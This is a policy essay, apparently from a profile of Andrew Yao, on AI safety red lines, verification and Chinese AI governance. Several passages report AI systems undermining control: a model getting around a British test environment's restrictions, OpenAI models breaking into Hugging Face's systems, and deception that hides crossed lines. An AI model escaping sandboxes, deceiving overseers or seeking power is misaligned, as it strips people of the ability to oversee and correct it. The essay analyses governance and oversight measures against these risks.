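The main objection to red lines is that they are hard to define and verify. Much of the Beijing list depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which two governments could easily read differently. The wording on self-improvement is clearer, but it may allow a company to have its AI design a more capable successor as long as the company approves and assists each step.

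Some red lines are harder to verify than others. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that they cover both what people do with AI and what AI systems do by themselves. To check the line on weapons, researchers can compare how well people perform a harmless stand-in task with and without a model's help. Power seeking is harder to test for because it might appear only in circumstances that testers didn't think to create. Deception is the hardest to check because a system that deceives people can also hide that it has crossed the other lines.

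The signatories anticipated part of this. In Beijing they asked for working tests before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing a line, and they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer thorough experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a regulator who had to prove that a model was dangerous would often have to let it through, whereas under the Beijing proposal the developer would have to wait. The statement sets no standard for what counts as convincing, so somebody must still decide that.

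The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. The signatories proposed that developers submit a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) before releasing any model above a set threshold. Independent auditors would review it, and monitoring would continue after release. National safety authorities would agree in advance on tripwires and contingency plans for emergencies. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the group also wanted research on ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and by each other. Without such methods, a treaty between rivals like the United States and China would depend largely on trust.

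As Futurism complained, the Venice statement on its own is fairly vague about what the risks are and how they might come about, but the Beijing list had already named several of them.

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as one of the hosts. It focused on deception and loss of control, which Yao had warned about a month earlier. The earlier statements mostly described what future systems might do, but this time the scientists said that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. They also wanted research on building safety into systems from the start.

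The Venice and Shanghai proposals do more to address verification than to define "unduly," which is no clearer than it was in Beijing. They specify who should do the checking and when, but most of the methods for checking have yet to be invented.

### London: misuse comes first

The statement from the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, is almost entirely about people misusing AI. Earlier dialogues had also warned about misuse, but they put more emphasis on AI systems escaping control. The signatories predicted that groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, a forecast specific enough to be tested. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

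The demands are also more practical. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, and to put the agreement into law. Trusted defenders would get early access to powerful models so that they could repair weaknesses first, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders. The scientists said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. They were especially worried about models with openly downloadable weights, because nobody can recall one after its release. The text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions loss of control only as one of the broader risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

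Yao may still worry about loss of control. Rivals may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists, whom neither side wants to arm, than to limit their own most advanced systems.

### The Science paper and the open letters

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Yao is third among its 25 authors, after Bengio and the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The paper estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It repeats the demand for a third of research budgets to go to safety, including work on making models honest, understanding how they work inside, and testing them for dangerous abilities.

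The paper covers governance in more detail than the early IDAIS statements. It calls on governments to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, and give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. For exceptionally capable future systems, it says governments should be ready to license development, pause it in response to worrying abilities, and require security strong enough to keep out state hackers. It also proposes rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. This is a sensible answer to people who think such rules are premature, because the strictest ones would apply only if the dangerous abilities arrived. In the meantime, the paper says companies should make "if-then" commitments, stating the safety measures they will take if they find specific abilities in their models.

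The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, went further than the red lines, which would forbid only particular behaviour and abilities. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, names Yao among the signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that both he and Zhang signed. Yao has also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, about the combination of AI and the life sciences.

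There is no good evidence that Yao signed the best-known letter on AI risk, the one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Leading Chinese AI figures signed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MIRI lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a signatory and mentions no signature by Yao.

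Yao is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which surveys the scientific evidence and is chaired by Bengio. A separate team wrote the report, so its findings are weaker evidence of Yao's own opinions than the statements he signed.

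## How far Yao has changed AI safety in China

Chinese leaders now talk publicly about AI escaping human control, a risk Yao has warned about since 2023. People disagree about how much he influenced this. Some think he and a few colleagues at Tsinghua made catastrophic risk a concern in Chinese policy. Others think the state mainly wants a voice in international discussions of AI, which these scientists help provide, and still puts development first at home.

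### The case that Tsinghua moved policy

Yao's closest allies at Tsinghua are Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet); Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped him start IDAIS. Academics in China often bring policy ideas to the country's leaders. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that Tsinghua does this especially well because it has technical experts, foreign contacts and access to officials in one place.

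Yao's contribution is prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and in June 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Singer and colleagues date the letter to 12 July, but the government web page they cite is filed under June. The letter shows that Yao has standing with the leadership, though not that Xi agrees with him about AI risk. A scientist whom Xi has praised can probably say more alarming things than most without getting into trouble.

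In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years. The meeting's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety, anquan (安全), also means security, so the phrase could cover anything from leaked data to an AI system that nobody can stop. The Party put the goal in a passage about public safety, alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. At least one senior official, in Jiangsu province, read the goal much as Yao would have, writing afterwards in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that China should research "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose models controllable.

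Official language on AI risk became stronger in 2025. In April the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Xi called for the same systems at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he said AI should "always remain under human control".

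That last phrase is older than Yao's campaign. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control". Fu had led work in 2019 on a set of principles that said AI should be safe and controllable. If anyone at Tsinghua deserves credit for the wording, it is more likely Xue than Yao. Yao may have done more to make human extinction a respectable subject for a Chinese scientist to raise, but that influence is much harder to trace in official texts.

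### What CnAISDA is

Both sides cite the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Fu has presented as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference responded warmly to Max Tegmark's comments about such an institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a Paris AI Action Summit side event hosted by Xue's governance institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

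CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-linked research body that evaluates AI systems. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry, is a more surprising member because it has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the development side. Tsinghua is at the centre, since CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at the university. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, counts Yao among the leaders and says he lends scientific credibility, while Fu does most of the public speaking.

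Its founding document proposes that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing what they learn. It also calls for scientific agreement on red lines, more spending on safety research, and ways to curb the spread of dangerous models.

In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and no role in testing Chinese models. Some of its members do run such tests, though the quality of the tests is not always clear. By contrast, Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests models itself.

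At the Shanghai conference a month later, CnAISDA held panels on the risks from AI agents and on technical ways to verify agreements. It also reissued voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed in December 2024. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget after the conference. By then, though, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it.

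The more substantial advance at that conference came from one of the members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Working with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, it published a procedure for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The tests used software from the British institute and covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had seldom looked at, such as strategic deception. This is real progress in Chinese AI safety, but it owes more to the Shanghai laboratory than to Yao's institute in Beijing.

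### The case that development still comes first

The state could have given CnAISDA the power to test Chinese developers' models if it had wanted to restrain those developers. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's goal to lead to a body with that power. Singer and colleagues think the scientists' concern is genuine, but conclude that the government backed the scientists mainly to take part in global discussions.

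The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The English version of its founding document calls for early warning *thresholds* for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, which implies a fixed point at which somebody must act. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. A translator may have introduced the second difference by accident, but both differences make the English version look more committed to safety.

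China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their systems, mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive content. The draft was stricter, but by the time the final version came out, the Party was trying to revive the economy after the pandemic, and the final text gave development and safety equal weight.

Officials still stress both speed and stability. After Xi compared AI to a horse that should run fast and steadily, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, explained that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, according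 to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The essay listed deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability first. It did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*.

Even so, Chinese leaders may take catastrophic risk seriously. A government can do that and still refuse to slow down, especially if it thinks its rival won't slow down either. Chinese regulators have also written about loss of control in documents addressed to Chinese companies, which is hard to explain if China raises the subject only for foreign audiences.

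### Do the warnings reach binding rules?

The best evidence of Yao's influence is a series of AI safety frameworks issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Self-copying and power seeking were both on the list of red lines Yao had signed in Beijing six months earlier, which is the closest match between his campaign and an official text. But both ideas had been common in Western writing on AI risk for years, so the drafters could have found them without Yao.

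The September 2025 version added the risk of a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it also warned that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and proposed removing sensitive material from training data. In a commentary on the regulator's website, covered by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap" in how China governs AI. The 2026 framework goes further, warning that AI's progress may start to accelerate itself (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

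These frameworks guide companies and regulators but don't have the force of law. In May 2026, several government departments jointly issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors but don't require it.

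A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. In the same month a leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment, so regulators can't treat loss of control as a purely American problem. But much of the regulatory system is still only proposed. In December Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, was calling for close monitoring of high-risk systems, rules on legal liability and red lines that forbid certain uses (*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, People's Daily, 2026).

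China can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. It has moved more slowly on catastrophic risk, which suggests that this has been a lower priority, though it is also harder to write rules against something that hasn't happened yet. A law that made developers test models for loss of control before release, and let a regulator block those that failed, would be strong evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

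In November 2026 *Qiushi* itself warned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It said AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for slowing AI development.

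Yao had been saying similar things for three years when the article appeared, but the timing doesn't establish that he influenced it. The article also came four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, two months after researchers at Anthropic warned publicly of human extinction, and just before Xi met Donald Trump. An earlier piece on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), discussed the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. To explain the debate, it cited Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sceptic Yann LeCun, but did not mention Yao. Drafts, or accounts from the people who wrote these documents, would be much better evidence of his influence than the dates.

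### Are the warnings sincere?

Some Americans suspect that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk to persuade the United States to slow down. Karson Elmgren, one of Singer's co-authors, argues against this in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Most of the material he uses is in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and much of it comes from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so it seems unlikely that the aim was to deceive foreigners.

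Elmgren gives three other scientists as examples. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, long before the subject could have won him much attention abroad. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

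Elmgren cautions that this evidence is limited because Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party, and some may repeat what officials tell them to say. Others may want to join a global club of far-sighted scientists, which he thinks is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow.

Elmgren's argument fits Yao less well. Yao's public warnings are fairly recent, and many of the best known come from meetings with Western scientists or statements published in English. Even his starkest remark in China, at the 2024 World AI Conference, had an international audience. He compared advanced AI to a new and much more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". His 2026 Shanghai lecture, which the Chinese press covered, is closer to what Elmgren looks for, but it dealt mostly with the mathematical limits of AI.

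In 2025 Yao signed the call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is another reason to believe him. China's government rejects even a slowdown, so a scientist who only repeated the official line would have had no reason to sign. A ban would also stop the Chinese companies that his former students run or work for, although a cynic could argue that it would hurt American companies most because they are ahead. He probably means what he says. More of his talks to Chinese audiences would help to confirm this, as would figures for how much his own institutes spend on safety research.

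Yao's sincerity about AI safety does not depend on the state's. Officials can promote a scientist who is honestly worried because his worries are useful to them, and he can accept the platform because it is useful to him.

### Does the Yao Class carry the concern?

Xu Wei of IIIS, the institute that houses the Yao Class, is among the leaders that CnAISDA lists on its website. This connects Yao's institute to China's main safety network through someone besides Yao, but it is weak evidence of what students learn or go on to do. AI Frontiers also ranks Tsinghua among the top producers of safety-related research, but that ranking covers the whole university, which has several groups in the field.

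Wu Yi, a Yao Class graduate, has an obvious link to AI safety because Stuart Russell supervised his doctorate at Berkeley. But Wu could have become interested in safety there as easily as in Beijing. Yao's most important allies in this work, Xue, Fu and Zhang Ya-Qin, came to AI risk from public policy, diplomacy and industry rather than from his classes.

Andrew Yao signed the Beijing red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval and help. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and perhaps the Yao Class graduate with the most influence over a frontier model, has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

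Yao Shunyu's remark doesn't contradict the red line, which permits self-improvement under human supervision, and calling the idea plain doesn't mean he thinks it is safe. But his tone differs clearly from that of the network his former teacher's institute helped to launch. The network warns of existential risk, while he talks about one of the main routes to it as ordinary engineering. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond human ability. If so, they would see self-improvement as a way to save researchers' time.

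Defenders of the class can reply that the people who build AI are best placed to make it safe, because they know how a model works, can change its training, and see problems before outsiders do. Zhou makes a related point, that developers should "make safe AI" instead of trying to make AI safe afterwards. A Yao Class graduate in charge of a model at Tencent could do more for safety than one who writes papers about it.

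Builders can do that, but they also have products to release and rivals to beat. Tencent signed the 2024 commitments, but signing required little of it. None of the Chinese companies that joined a similar international pledge at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled it when AI Frontiers reviewed their record, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Another difficulty is that SafeWork-R1, the main attempt by Zhou's laboratory at a model with safety built in, did not obviously differ much from models trained in the usual way, according to Elmgren.

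Andrew Yao has signed statements that call for independent auditors, so he does not think AI developers' knowledge is enough on its own. The share of computing power and staff that his former students' companies give to safety would be a fair measure of whether those students agree with him. Finding out whether the Yao Class influenced that share would also require asking the graduates and comparing them with equally talented people who studied elsewhere.
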